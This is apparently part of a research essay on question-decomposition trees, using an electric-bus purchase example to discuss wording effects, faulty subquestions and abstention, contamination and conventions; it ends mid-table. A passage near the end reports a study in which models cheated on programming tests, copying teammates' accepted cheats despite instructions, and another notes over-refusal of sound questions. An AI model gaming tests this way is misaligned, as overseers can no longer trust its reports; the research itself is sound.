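$$D_{\text{different wording}} - D_{\text{same wording}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a-q_a)^2$$

where each D is the probability that two answers differ. The right-hand side is zero only if the wording makes no difference to any answer's probability. With few repeats, the measured value can still come out slightly below zero by chance.

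Squaring makes moderate effects look small. If one wording gives 1.2 kWh 90% of the time and another gives it 60% of the time, and both give 1.8 kWh otherwise, the wording effect is only 9 points, even though the frequencies differ by 30. The frequency of each answer under each wording is therefore worth reporting too.

The same test works for people if each wording goes to a different random group, because people remember earlier versions. People disagree with one another even on identical wording, but the subtraction removes that disagreement, so the result is comparable with a model's. Twenty people per node is expensive, so most experimenters would have to test a sample of nodes.

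To find out which effect is responsible, the experimenter can vary one thing at a time. One set of versions changes only the format, another adds a missing condition such as heating, and a third inserts a number. Yes-or-no nodes should also have a version that reverses the question.

Testing a subquestion with ordinary paraphrases usually won't reveal that it is underspecified. The paraphrase "What is an electric bus's consumption per km?" leaves out winter, as the original did, so a worker may answer 1.2 kWh every time and the measured wording effect will be zero. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* used judges to discard rewrites that failed their checks, which is good practice for testing format but would also discard a version that added the missing condition. To catch the omission, someone who can see the parent's question should write a few versions based on what the parent needs,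 without looking at the original subquestion. If the worker answers 1.8 kWh to those versions, the fault lies with whoever wrote the subquestion, and replacing the worker would not help.

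## Subquestions that have no good answer

For some subquestions, any direct answer will be a guess or a mistake, even if the worker reads the question correctly. The useful reply is to point out the problem with the question.

A subquestion can have no good answer for four reasons. It has a false premise if it assumes something untrue, as "How much more does an electric bus cost after the €30,000 state grant?" does when there is no such grant. It lacks information if the worker needs a fact that nobody supplied, such as the distance driven when the question is about the yearly electricity bill. It is ambiguous if it has several reasonable readings, like the question about a bus's consumption that didn't mention winter heating. A sound question can also be beyond the worker's means, because the answer is in a contract the worker can't open or the calculation is too hard.

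Researchers use "abstention" for any reply that declines to answer directly, whether it corrects the premise, asks for the missing fact or admits ignorance. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) suggests that a model which fails to abstain is answering a different question from the one it was asked. The grant example fits this well, because a worker who subtracts €30,000 from the €200,000 price difference and returns €170,000 has correctly answered how much more a bus would cost if the grant existed.

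### Why trees produce faulty questions

A parent writes its subquestions before it knows the facts, so some subquestions rest on guesses. Somebody working on the purchase node might remember a grant for electric buses, forget that it was in another country, and ask how large it is. The risk of asking such a question is greatest when the parent writes all its subquestions at once, since "How large is the grant?" only makes sense if the answer to "Is there a grant?" is yes. Asking one question at a time avoids this but takes longer.

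With the invented grant, 12 electric buses cost €2.04 million extra instead of €2.4 million. The root answer is still yes, but by €480,000 instead of €120,000, so scoring only the yes or no would miss the fault. If electricity cost €0.17 per kWh, the right answer would be no, by €24,000, and the invented grant would change it to yes, by €336,000.

The worker who receives the question can't easily tell that its premise is unconfirmed. It sees only a price list and one sentence, and another node may already have confirmed the grant. It is reasonable for a worker to trust premises it can't check, because parents pass on what they learned elsewhere in the tree and most of these premises are probably true. A worker who objected to every unconfirmed premise would reject many sound questions. The parent can help by giving the source of each assumed fact or marking it as a guess.

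No published study seems to have counted faulty subquestions in decomposition trees. CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, allows a rough comparison. About a quarter of its questions rest on a false presupposition, according to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026). People post there about things they don't yet understand, and a parent writing subquestions is in much the same position, although one told to avoid assumptions should do better.

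### How often models object

The broadest test of models is by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that called for abstention, drawn from 20 datasets, along with sound questions for comparison. Results varied enormously. Models abstained on nearly all the questions in a set about things nobody knows, and on almost none in a set of medical cases that lacked key details. Making a model larger hardly helped, even from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. (The model that judged the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences mean little.)

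It seems to matter a great deal how obvious the defect is. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) made faulty arithmetic problems in several ways. In one set, they attached the wrong question to a story, so that a problem about cookies ended with a question about how many pencils somebody had. In another, they deleted one necessary number and changed nothing else. The table shows how often some of the models objected.

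| Model | Wrong question attached | One number deleted | Complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 46.9% | 0.5% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 55.7% | 0.3% |
| o3-mini | 93.0% | 23.7% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

Faulty subquestions in a tree will mostly resemble the problems with a deleted number, because a parent rarely asks about something unrelated to its problem. The last column shows that these models almost never objected to a complete problem, which is encouraging.

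Models also easily miss false premises that occur naturally. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* used 500 sound questions and 500 with false premises from the CREPE dataset, and found that models answered both equally fluently. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound helped little. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the others 0.84. Some signals separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly on an older benchmark but only moderately well on CREPE, which suggests that the older benchmark's unanswerable questions were recognisable by their style.

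Models differ widely in how they handle questions that have no good answer. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's own device with 110 questions about things like nonexistent entities. It invented an answer 69% of the time, while other small models did so 42 to 62 percentage points less often. BullshitBench v2, a test described by the model-ranking site Arena, has 100 nonsensical questions built from real technical terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48% and GPT-4o-mini 2%.

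Those scores call for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top scorer, was also one of the three judges, and the judges agreed only about 80% of the time. The test also has no sound questions, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Still, the gap between 2% and 91% is far too wide for the judging to explain, and a single figure for how often models in general catch faulty questions would be meaningless.

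### Whether reasoning training helps

Most of the evidence in 2025 suggested that a model doesn't notice more faults when it thinks for longer, and may notice fewer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from and found that reasoning training had reduced abstention by 24% on average. When they let one of the reasoning models think for longer, its accuracy on sound questions rose, but its abstention on faulty ones stayed level or fell.

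*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) made the same kind of comparison across six model families and also concluded that reasoning training was to blame. On BullshitBench, extra reasoning lowered the scores of most model families other than Anthropic's.

The likely cause is training. Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, so a model gets no reward for declining to answer and sometimes gets one for guessing. Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on problems with a number deleted, compared with 1,226 on complete ones. When asked only "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

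Models often notice the fault in a question and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to read the chains of thought of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The chain mentioned the missing information in 45% of cases, but the model declined to answer in only 19%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. In a decomposition tree, a warning left out of the final answer never reaches the parent.

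An experimenter who has the chains can search them for such warnings, but some will be false alarms. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models also express doubts about sound questions before answering them.

The harm doesn't seem to be an unavoidable effect of reasoning. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, objected to more of the problems with a deleted number than GPT-4o did. Gu and colleagues largely reversed the effect by training models to write a short judgement of whether a question was answerable before starting on it, and to stop if it wasn't. The DeepSeek model's abstention rate on faulty questions rose from 19% to 88.5%. Without training, an instruction to check first that all the necessary information was there raised it to 53%. The newest frontier models came out after all these tests, so anyone using one should test it.

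### Whether people object more often

Fan and colleagues write that humans are "often immune" to missing premises, but they report no test of people. Psychological research gives reason to doubt this common assumption. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's and the researchers had told them that some questions might be faulty.

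This effect, the Moses illusion, is strong when the false detail resembles the true one, but people rarely miss a name that has nothing to do with the story. A state grant fits into a question about electric buses, so people could easily overlook it. Unlike Erickson and Mattson's participants, they would also lack the knowledge to spot the mistake.

People may also be reluctant to reject a question when the answer options look plausible. Radadia and Karande (2016), in *Feasibility of Post-Editing Speech Transcriptions with a Mismatched Crowd*, played single words in five languages to crowd workers, who chose between four spellings and "none of the above". In half of the sets, all four spellings were wrong. Most workers failed to choose "none of the above" when these sets contained similar-sounding spellings, so the researchers analysed only the sets that included the right answer.

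This is weak evidence about people at ordinary nodes. Most of the workers did not know the language they were hearing, so they had little basis for ruling out a spelling that sounded close. But a node worker who gets a question on an unfamiliar subject and cannot see the rest of the tree is sometimes in a similar position.

Tsvilodub and colleagues made the most direct comparison and found that people abstained more reliably than every reasoning model tested on the same benchmarks. They recruited 126 people online and showed each six questions, some sound and some faulty. Participants first chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was wrong. They identified faulty questions at a rate above chance, though they were better at recognising sound ones, at least in mathematics.

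Several features of the study favored the people. They saw an example of each kind of question beforehand, and the form made them decide whether each question was answerable before they tried to answer it. The models also got a warning, but no such form, and Gu and colleagues' results suggest that deciding this first makes a large difference. The analysis also excluded the 43 participants who failed an attention check, who might well have missed the most faults. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the best models have.

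So the assumption holds when attentive people who have been warned are compared with small and mid-sized reasoning models. Nobody seems to have compared unwarned people with a frontier model, but the model might well do better, given the Moses illusion and the 91% on BullshitBench.

People and models also supply missing information differently when they fail to object to a question. Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that people drew on their own circumstances, such as naming their own country's leader when asked "Who is the prime minister?" Models tended to make up a typical number and calculate with it. If a question about the yearly electricity bill omits the distance driven, a person might use the mileage of buses in their own town, while a model might assume 60,000 km.

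### Objecting to a sound question

Abstaining can also be a mistake. In *DecompSR*, McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) generated stories that place objects on a grid, such as "A is to the left of B", and asked models where one object lay relative to another. Accuracy fell as the number of statements a model had to link increased from one to 100. Most reasoning models were close to chance at ten statements, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approached chance at 100.

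As the problems got deeper, ordinary language models tended to guess, while reasoning models started to abstain. McPheat and colleagues counted abstentions as wrong because a separate logic program had confirmed that every question had exactly one answer. They don't report how often each model abstained. Their finding is compatible with the studies in which reasoning models abstain too little, since a model can fail to object to a short question with a missing number and still give up on a long one that contains everything it needs.

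In a decomposition tree, the wording of an abstention affects what the parent does next. "There is not enough information" is false here and might send the parent looking for facts it already has. "I could not work this out" is true and useful, because the parent can then split the question further. A guess among eight directions gives the parent nothing to act on. The reply form should therefore have separate options for a faulty question and for one the worker can't answer.

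### Planting defects

To measure how often workers catch faulty questions, an experimenter has to know which questions are faulty. The simplest method is to plant some in extra nodes. Each worker sees only part of the tree, so they can't tell an extra node from a real one, and its answer can't affect the root answer because no other node uses it.

The experimenter takes a sound subquestion and makes a faulty version by deleting a necessary condition or adding a false premise. Fan and colleagues had people check that their altered problems were unsolvable. This check is necessary because a worker can sometimes work out a missing number from the remaining information. The two versions should go to different workers. The faulty version should read as naturally as the sound one, or workers may learn to recognise faulty questions by their style, as seems to have happened with the older benchmark.

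Every worker needs the same three ways to reply: an answer, "this question is faulty, because ...", and "I can't answer this with what I have". Fixed wording lets a program count the replies. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses the exact phrase "I don't know", which removes the need for a judge model. An objection should count as correct only if its reason matches the planted defect, since a worker may reject a faulty question for an unrelated reason.

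Workers also need a reward for objecting, because people who earn money only for answers will answer instead. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and a justified objection or an honest "I can't answer" earns c. A worker who wants the most points should then answer only when the chance of being right is above c. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* puts a sentence in the model's prompt that indicates the value of abstaining, from 0.2 to 0.8. Experimenters should report what they told and paid their workers, because a warning or a bonus will change the result.

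The two figures to report are the hit rate (the share of faulty questions that workers flag) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound questions they reject). Both are worth reporting separately for each kind of defect. With 100 planted defects and a true hit rate of 60%, the measured rate will usually be within 10 points of the truth. If 5% of nodes contain a planted defect, getting 100 defects takes 2,000 nodes, or 100 trees of 20 nodes each.

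### What gets through

Let d be the share of subquestions that are faulty, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. If the n nodes are independent,

$$P(\text{unflagged defect}) = 1-\bigl(1-d(1-h)\bigr)^n$$

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1-\bigl(1-(1-d)f\bigr)^n$$

With 5% of questions faulty and 60% of those flagged, each node has a 2% chance of containing an unflagged defect. In a 20-node tree, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. If a quarter of the questions were faulty, as on the Reddit forum, the chance would be 88%. Both figures would be lower if the defects clustered, for example if one careless parent wrote several of them.

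The next table uses Gu and colleagues' rates for the DeepSeek model in the formulas, with 20 nodes and 5% of questions faulty. The faulty questions they tested were all missing information, so the rates for questions with false premises could be quite different.

| Version of the model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Trees with an unflagged defect | Trees with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
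| Original | 18.6% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Told to check first | 52.7% | 0.4% | 38% | 7% |
| Trained to judge first | 88.5% | 7.6% | 11% | 78% |

The trained model's extra refusals, which Gu and colleagues describe as a mild drawback, are a considerable problem in a tree where most questions are sound. About 62% of the trained model's objections would be to sound questions, compared with 13% for the model that only had the instruction. A parent who gets mostly unfounded objections may start to ignore them.

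The trained version is probably better, despite its false alarms, when the parent is a model that can respond to an objection by rereading and resending the question for a fraction of a cent. If the parent is a person with 15 minutes, the simple instruction looks better, and it needs no training.

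## What workers know from outside the node

A decomposition tree shows how well workers do with a limited view only if their view is in fact limited. People remember earlier nodes, and models may have read a node's source material in training. Contamination is knowledge about the rest of the tree that a worker was not supposed to have. It tends to make a tree look better than it is, because a worker who has guessed the root question can make up for a bad split without anyone noticing.

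### People who have seen the tree before

Ought ran into this problem in an experiment on judging arguments, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Other participants judged the argument one step at a time, without seeing the review or the other steps. There were few participants, so many of them judged several steps of the same tree.

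When it could, Ought avoided scheduling people to a tree they had already worked on. It also asked participants whether they were contaminated and discarded their judgements if they were. Nobody saw both the one-level and the two-level version of the same argument. The two-level trees received about 32 judgements each and the one-level versions about seven, so avoiding all repeats would have required about 39 people per argument.

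Ought's participants had little reason to lie about contamination, unlike crowd workers who have used a chatbot. But an earlier node can influence people without their knowing, so asking them reveals only the contamination they notice.

Repeats are common when nodes go to people at random. With n nodes and m people, the chance that at least one person gets two nodes from the same tree is

$$P(\text{repeat}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{m}\right)$$

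If each node is assigned at random from a pool of 100 people, the chance that at least one person gets more than one node is 31% for the nine-node bus tree and 87% for a 20-node tree. A study that compares small trees with large ones would therefore have more workers in the large trees who had seen another node, and might attribute an improvement to finer splitting when it came from those workers' memory.

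An experimenter can measure how much contamination matters, for human or model workers, by introducing it deliberately. At a sample of nodes, the experimenter shows a random half of the workers the root question along with their own, then compares their answers with the other half's. If the answers are the same, accidental leaks of the root question probably do little harm.

### Traces of unrelated work

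Even if nobody works on the same tree twice, one node can affect the next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in labels from Mechanical Turk. For ratings on a scale, they fitted the model

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \eta$$

Here Y_t is a worker's score for item t, Y_{t−1} is the same worker's score for the previous item, G_t is a reference score from experts or the average of many workers, and η is random noise. If workers judge each item by itself, β₁ is zero.

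They found effects in both directions. On two tasks with only two possible labels, workers tended to avoid the label they had just given, perhaps because they felt that a run of identical answers had to end. When workers rated translations, those that followed a good translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one.

Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced that gap to 0.12, because they all saw the translations in the same order and so made the same mistake. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns the bias into noise that averaging can reduce. The effect also shrank as good workers got used to the scale (β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last), so a few practice items should help. For ratings of emotion in headlines, however, they found no significant effect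 among the better workers.

Judgements can also drift over a whole batch. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed labels that 908 people gave to tweets in batches of 50. The last tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". The specialists reading breast scans also became less willing to raise an alarm. The tweet annotators may have been tired or influenced by earlier tweets, but the study can't separate these causes because everybody saw a batch's tweets in the same order. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a tendency to give lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

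The effect can be much larger when workers choose their own words. Newell and Ruths (2016), in *How One Microtask Affects Another*, asked people to give five labels to each of ten images. The last five images were the same for everyone. The first five showed food to one group and scenes such as dance and sport to the other. From the labels on the last five images alone, a program could tell which group a worker was in about 76% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. If a program is right with frequency a, the share θ of one group's answers that does not overlap with the other's is at least

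$$\theta \ge 2a-1$$

which is 51% here. In a second experiment with different images, the figure was 31% overall and still 12% on the fifth shared image. Stating the study's purpose had as strong an effect only when people had to repeat the purpose back.

Habits from earlier questions have little room to affect an answer about the price of electricity, since there is only one right answer. They probably affect splitting more. A worker who has just split three questions into lists of costs may do the same with the next one and leave out safety. Asking about contamination would not reveal the problem, because the worker remembers nothing about the tree.

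A strict rule also loses some benefits of familiarity. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) gave people short series of editing tasks. People took 15 seconds to check a sentence for a repeated word after doing the same kind of check twice on other sentences, and 18.5 seconds after doing two different checks on the same sentence. With harder tasks, such as paraphrasing, people found the last task less demanding if the earlier ones had used the same sentence. The order made no detectable difference to quality.

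For simple nodes, an experimenter can save time by giving one person the price questions from several trees, which tells that person little about any one tree. Hard nodes are more difficult to assign this way, because the familiarity that helps a worker answer them is also contamination.

### Models that already know the answer

Even in a fresh call, a model may know the document or the answer from training. Ebert's reviews are on the web, so a model might judge a claim about one of them from memory and ignore the quotations.

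Ought tested people for outside knowledge by showing them the claims without evidence. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and they guessed right on 20 of 51, no better than chance. A current model might do considerably better. If so, a right answer from the tree would be poor evidence that the argument had helped.

The same check works for other trees. Before the run, the experimenter asks the model the root question several times without the evidence. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) uses the term "context gain" for the score with a text minus the score without it. A yes-or-no root question needs to ask for a figure as well, because a model that knows nothing about the town will sometimes answer "yes" to the bus question but is very unlikely to guess €120,000.

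A model that answers correctly without the evidence may remember the source, but *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* points out that it may also have used general knowledge or a clue in the question, or been lucky. For *RECON*, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) wrote 1,604 questions about invented criminal, medical and financial cases, which no model could have read about. At least two of three models still answered 190 of them (11.8%) correctly without the case files. Luck could explain much of this, since if three models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least two would be right 16% of the time, though some of the questions were harder to guess. Moharir and colleagues dropped all 190 from their main evaluation, which is sensible whatever the cause, because a question that a model can answer without the evidence is a poor test of whether the tree used it.

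A model that fails without the evidence may still get help from memory when it has the evidence. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) made two versions of a large set of linked documents, one with real names and one with the names consistently replaced, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The facts and the reasoning were otherwise the same, but models did better with the real names. Giving them the documents narrowed the gap in some cases but didn't close it, so outside knowledge helped even when the models could read the text.

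Other tests measure whether models remember exact wording, and their results are easy to misread. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), models had to pick the original description of a place from a set that included altered copies. One model, Jev-1.14, picked the original 28.6% of the time, slightly above the 25% expected by chance. But it picked the original 30.6% of the time when the descriptions had never been online, so something about the style must have distinguished the originals from the copies.

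*KMMMU* (2026) gave models the first 35% of an exam question and asked them to continue it. They usually didn't attempt to, so the test doesn't show how much they remembered. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used a different test, which flagged 72.5% of a sample from the exam benchmark MMLU as memorised, averaged over six models. Random guessing would give a far lower figure, but unpublished questions would be a stricter comparison.

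The simplest remedy is new material, such as reviews written after the model's training ended, but it doesn't stay new for long. *SynthWorlds* gives the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 question set that models were supposed to be unable to answer without the accompanying text. Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26% on it without the text. Experimenters should therefore repeat the no-evidence test with every new model.

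Invented or altered material stays useful for longer, provided nobody publishes it. Altering a fact also helps the experimenter detect when a worker relies on memory. If electricity really costs €0.15 but the experimenter's copy of the tariff sheet lists €0.19, a worker who answers €0.15 probably relied on memory. This applies to people too, since a bus driver may already know what diesel costs.

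Gu, Bhat and colleagues point out that it can be unclear why a model fails on invented material. The reasoning may be too hard, or the model may lack background knowledge it normally relies on. Running the real and invented versions side by side helps distinguish these causes.

### Siblings that use different conventions

Keeping nodes separate creates the opposite problem, because workers who know nothing about each other's answers may choose different units, definitions or assumptions. In the bus tree, 12 electric buses save €252,000 a year on energy. Over ten years that adds up to €2.52 million, but many accountants would discount the later savings, since money now is worth more than the same amount later. At a discount rate r, with savings counted at the end of each year, the total is

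$$252{,}000 \times \frac{1-(1+r)^{-10}}{r}$$

At 3% this comes to €2.15 million. The buses cost the town an extra €2.4 million at the start, so the root answer changes from yes, by €120,000, to no, by €250,000. The answer is no at any rate above about 0.9%. Neither the original question nor any subquestion mentioned discounting, so the root answer depends on a convention that no node received.

Mixed conventions can also produce an answer that no single convention supports. Suppose everything is taxed at 20%. The diesel and purchase workers include the tax in their figures, and the electricity worker leaves it out. The root answer is still yes, by €120,000. If all the figures included tax, electricity would cost €0.216 per km and the saving would be €2.304 million, less than the €2.4 million extra for the buses. If all of them left it out, the saving would be €1.92 million, less than the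 €2 million extra. The answer is therefore no under either convention. Each worker reported its price correctly, so checking the nodes one by one would find no error.

It is unclear whether human or model workers make conflicting assumptions more often. People's assumptions vary with their circumstances. Calls to one model may use the same default, which helps with consistency but could mean that every node uses the wrong convention. Differences in how sibling questions are worded could still lead to different defaults.

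*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), an early study, measured both a benefit and a drawback of separate contexts. It tested a model from the time of Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. When the model split each question, answered the subquestions in fresh contexts, and used the answers to choose an option, it was right 81.8% of the time. When it wrote and answered its subquestions in a single context, it was right 85.6% of the time. Part of the loss may come from subquestions that could not be answered without the missing context. The model sometimes repeated such a question and failed again.

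When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 29.1 points with subquestions answered in a single context, but by only 9.2 points with separate contexts. It fell by 21.3 points with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which used no subquestions. Keeping the suggestion away from the subquestions therefore protected accuracy, since splitting the question within a single context gave no protection. The model is long out of date, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training might change the trade-off.

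### When model calls share a history

Letting later calls read earlier ones would prevent some clashes, but it would also expose the later calls to earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models had a list that paired each word with a number. At every turn they received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The experimenters then replaced some of a model's past answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.

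Larger models handled long histories better. Those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Removing the history reduced this problem, while telling models to check their own answers didn't fully solve it.

Reasoning models were the exception. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate when every past answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring back. For a tree of reasoning models, the risk that past errors will cause new ones is therefore a weaker reason to use fresh calls than it once was.

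Newer evidence suggests that reasoning models can still pick up bad methods from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave models programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told the models to report any problem they could not solve as specified. In some conditions, a model could read a record of its teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected.

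Only 7% of models cheated when they worked alone. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the record still showed other models a way to pass the test, and 34% of those that saw the cheats also cheated.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of the models that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh model took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance with 168 models in each group.

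Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 cases, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did. Nodes in a decomposition tree rarely come with a faulty test, but workers who see in a shared log that a checker accepted a guessed price could plausibly guess more often themselves.

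### Conventions, rotation and fresh calls

Fresh calls are the best default for models. They prevent contamination and stop bad methods from spreading, and they require little beyond resending some text. They don't help with memorised material, and they make clashes between conventions more likely. If a worker needs something from an earlier node, Vaid's results support passing on short notes rather than the whole conversation.

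Rotation is the nearest equivalent for people. Each person works on at most one node per tree and gets their nodes in a separate random order. This requires a larger pool of workers and loses the benefits of familiarity. Workers can still be influenced by other trees they have worked on, although the random order makes that influence less likely to bias them all in the same direction.

Neither measure specifies which units or definitions to use, so the tree also needs a written list of conventions. For the bus tree, it could read: "Amounts are in euros and include tax. Savings are not discounted. Consumption is an average over a full year." Every worker should get the same list, and it must be short because human workers have to read it within their time limit.

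The list of conventions can leak information. The worker looking up an electricity price can infer from a line about discounting that somebody is considering an investment. It is better to list only the conventions that a parent can't correct for afterwards, and to have workers state the others they used in their answers, as in "€0.15 per kWh, without tax". A parent that knows the tax rate can convert that figure.

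The list should also leave out how answers get accepted. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 models cheated after reading that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, even though they had seen no example of cheating. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

The experimenter should fix the list of conventions before the run, since adding to it after seeing which trees fail would bring in knowledge of the whole tree. A bad convention would also affect every node, so disputed conventions are worth varying. The bus tree gives opposite root answers at discount rates of 0% and 3%, and a study should report both.

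## How workers weigh the answers returned to them

Even when every node follows the same conventions, a child answer can contradict what the worker at the combining node already believes. Suppose the worker at the bus tree's electricity-cost node remembers that an electric bus uses 1.2 kWh per km, but the child answer is 1.8. The higher figure may include winter heating or be a mistake, and a worker who sees only the number can't tell which.

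Psychologists who study advice have a measure for what the worker does next. Applied to a child answer, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{child answer} - \text{initial}}$$

where "initial" is the worker's own estimate before seeing the child answer and "final" is the figure the worker then uses. A weight of 0 means that the worker ignored the child answer, and a weight of 1 means that the worker adopted it. Here the final figure is 1.2 + 0.6w. The root answer changes at about 1.33 kWh per km, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.22.

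| Weight on the child answer | Consumption used (kWh per km) | Energy saving | Root answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | €2.52 million | Yes, by €120,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | €2.466 million | Yes, by €66,000 |
| 0.22 | 1.33 | €2.4 million | Break-even |
| 0.4 | 1.44 | €2.304 million | No, by €96,000 |
| 1 | 1.80 | €1.98 million | No, by €420,000 |

### Errors at combining nodes

There is some evidence that combining answers is a weak point. *PRoH* (Zai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a question into subquestions, looks up each one in a network of facts taken from documents, and writes a final answer from what it found. Of the system's errors, 43% were traced to writing the final answer, 33% to planning, and the fewest to looking up the subquestions.

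These shares are rough. The paper doesn't explain how the team assigned errors to stages or how many errors it examined, and the model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The last stage also had to choose between answers from competing plans, so the 43% covers more than misjudged child answers. Cai and colleagues found that planning was the bottleneck in their trees, but they used the same model to write every final answer, so they couldn't measure how much a better combiner would help.

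### How much weight people give to advice

In a typical advice experiment, a person estimates a quantity such as the distance between two cities, sees somebody else's estimate, and may then revise. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) calls people's tendency to favour their own opinion "egocentric discounting". *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites two figures for the typical weight people give to advice, 0.2 to 0.3 from a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal and 0.39 from a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues. In the bus tree, the two ends of the older range give different answers, yes by €12,000 at a weight of 0.2 and no by €42,000 at 0.3.

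If two people are equally good at a task and their errors are independent, the best weight for each to give the other's answer is 0.5, so people usually give advice too little weight. In the meta-analysis, the description of the adviser mattered most. The average weight was 0.48 for advisers who sounded like experts, 0.38 for those described neutrally and 0.32 for those who sounded like poor advisers. With no sign of the adviser's quality, people gave more weight to advice on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts (0.55) than on questions with a definite answer (0.35). The adults' age and gender made no detectable difference.

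One explanation for the discounting is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. A parent who receives only a number sees none of the child's reasons. Yaniv et al. (2012) add that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. Sending the consumption question to eight children instead of two may therefore hardly change a human parent's answer.

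Discounting may also be more reasonable than it looks. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that people bring habits from a world in which trusting the wrong adviser can do serious harm. A parent in a tree built to check an untrustworthy model has the same reason for caution, but that reason hardly applies when every worker is trying to help.

People often pick one of the two numbers instead of compromising, so an average weight can hide what individuals do. If every parent gives the child answer a weight of 0.4, all the bus trees return no. If 40% of parents adopt the child answer and 60% ignore it, the average weight is still 0.4, but 60% of the trees return yes.

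### When supplied text contradicts a model's memory

Most research on models measures how often they accept a text that contradicts what they learned in training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models 1,294 questions along with documents, some of which had the answer altered. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and the model was wrong, both followed it 90% of the time.

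Models accepted mild errors more often than extreme ones, and accepted more errors when they had been unsure of their own answer. In one example, GPT-4o initially answered that the maximum daily dose of a drug was 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted the figure from a document that gave 30 mg and from one that gave 45 mg, but returned to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. A child answer of 1.8 kWh instead of 1.2 kWh is too high by a factor of 1.5, as the 45 mg dose was, so a model would be unlikely to reject it as implausible.

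Newer models can be far more deferential. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then asked them about that fact. The table shows how often they gave the false answer when they were given the sentence alone, when they had already answered in the same conversation, and when they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

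| Model | Sentence alone | After answering first | Told to use own knowledge |
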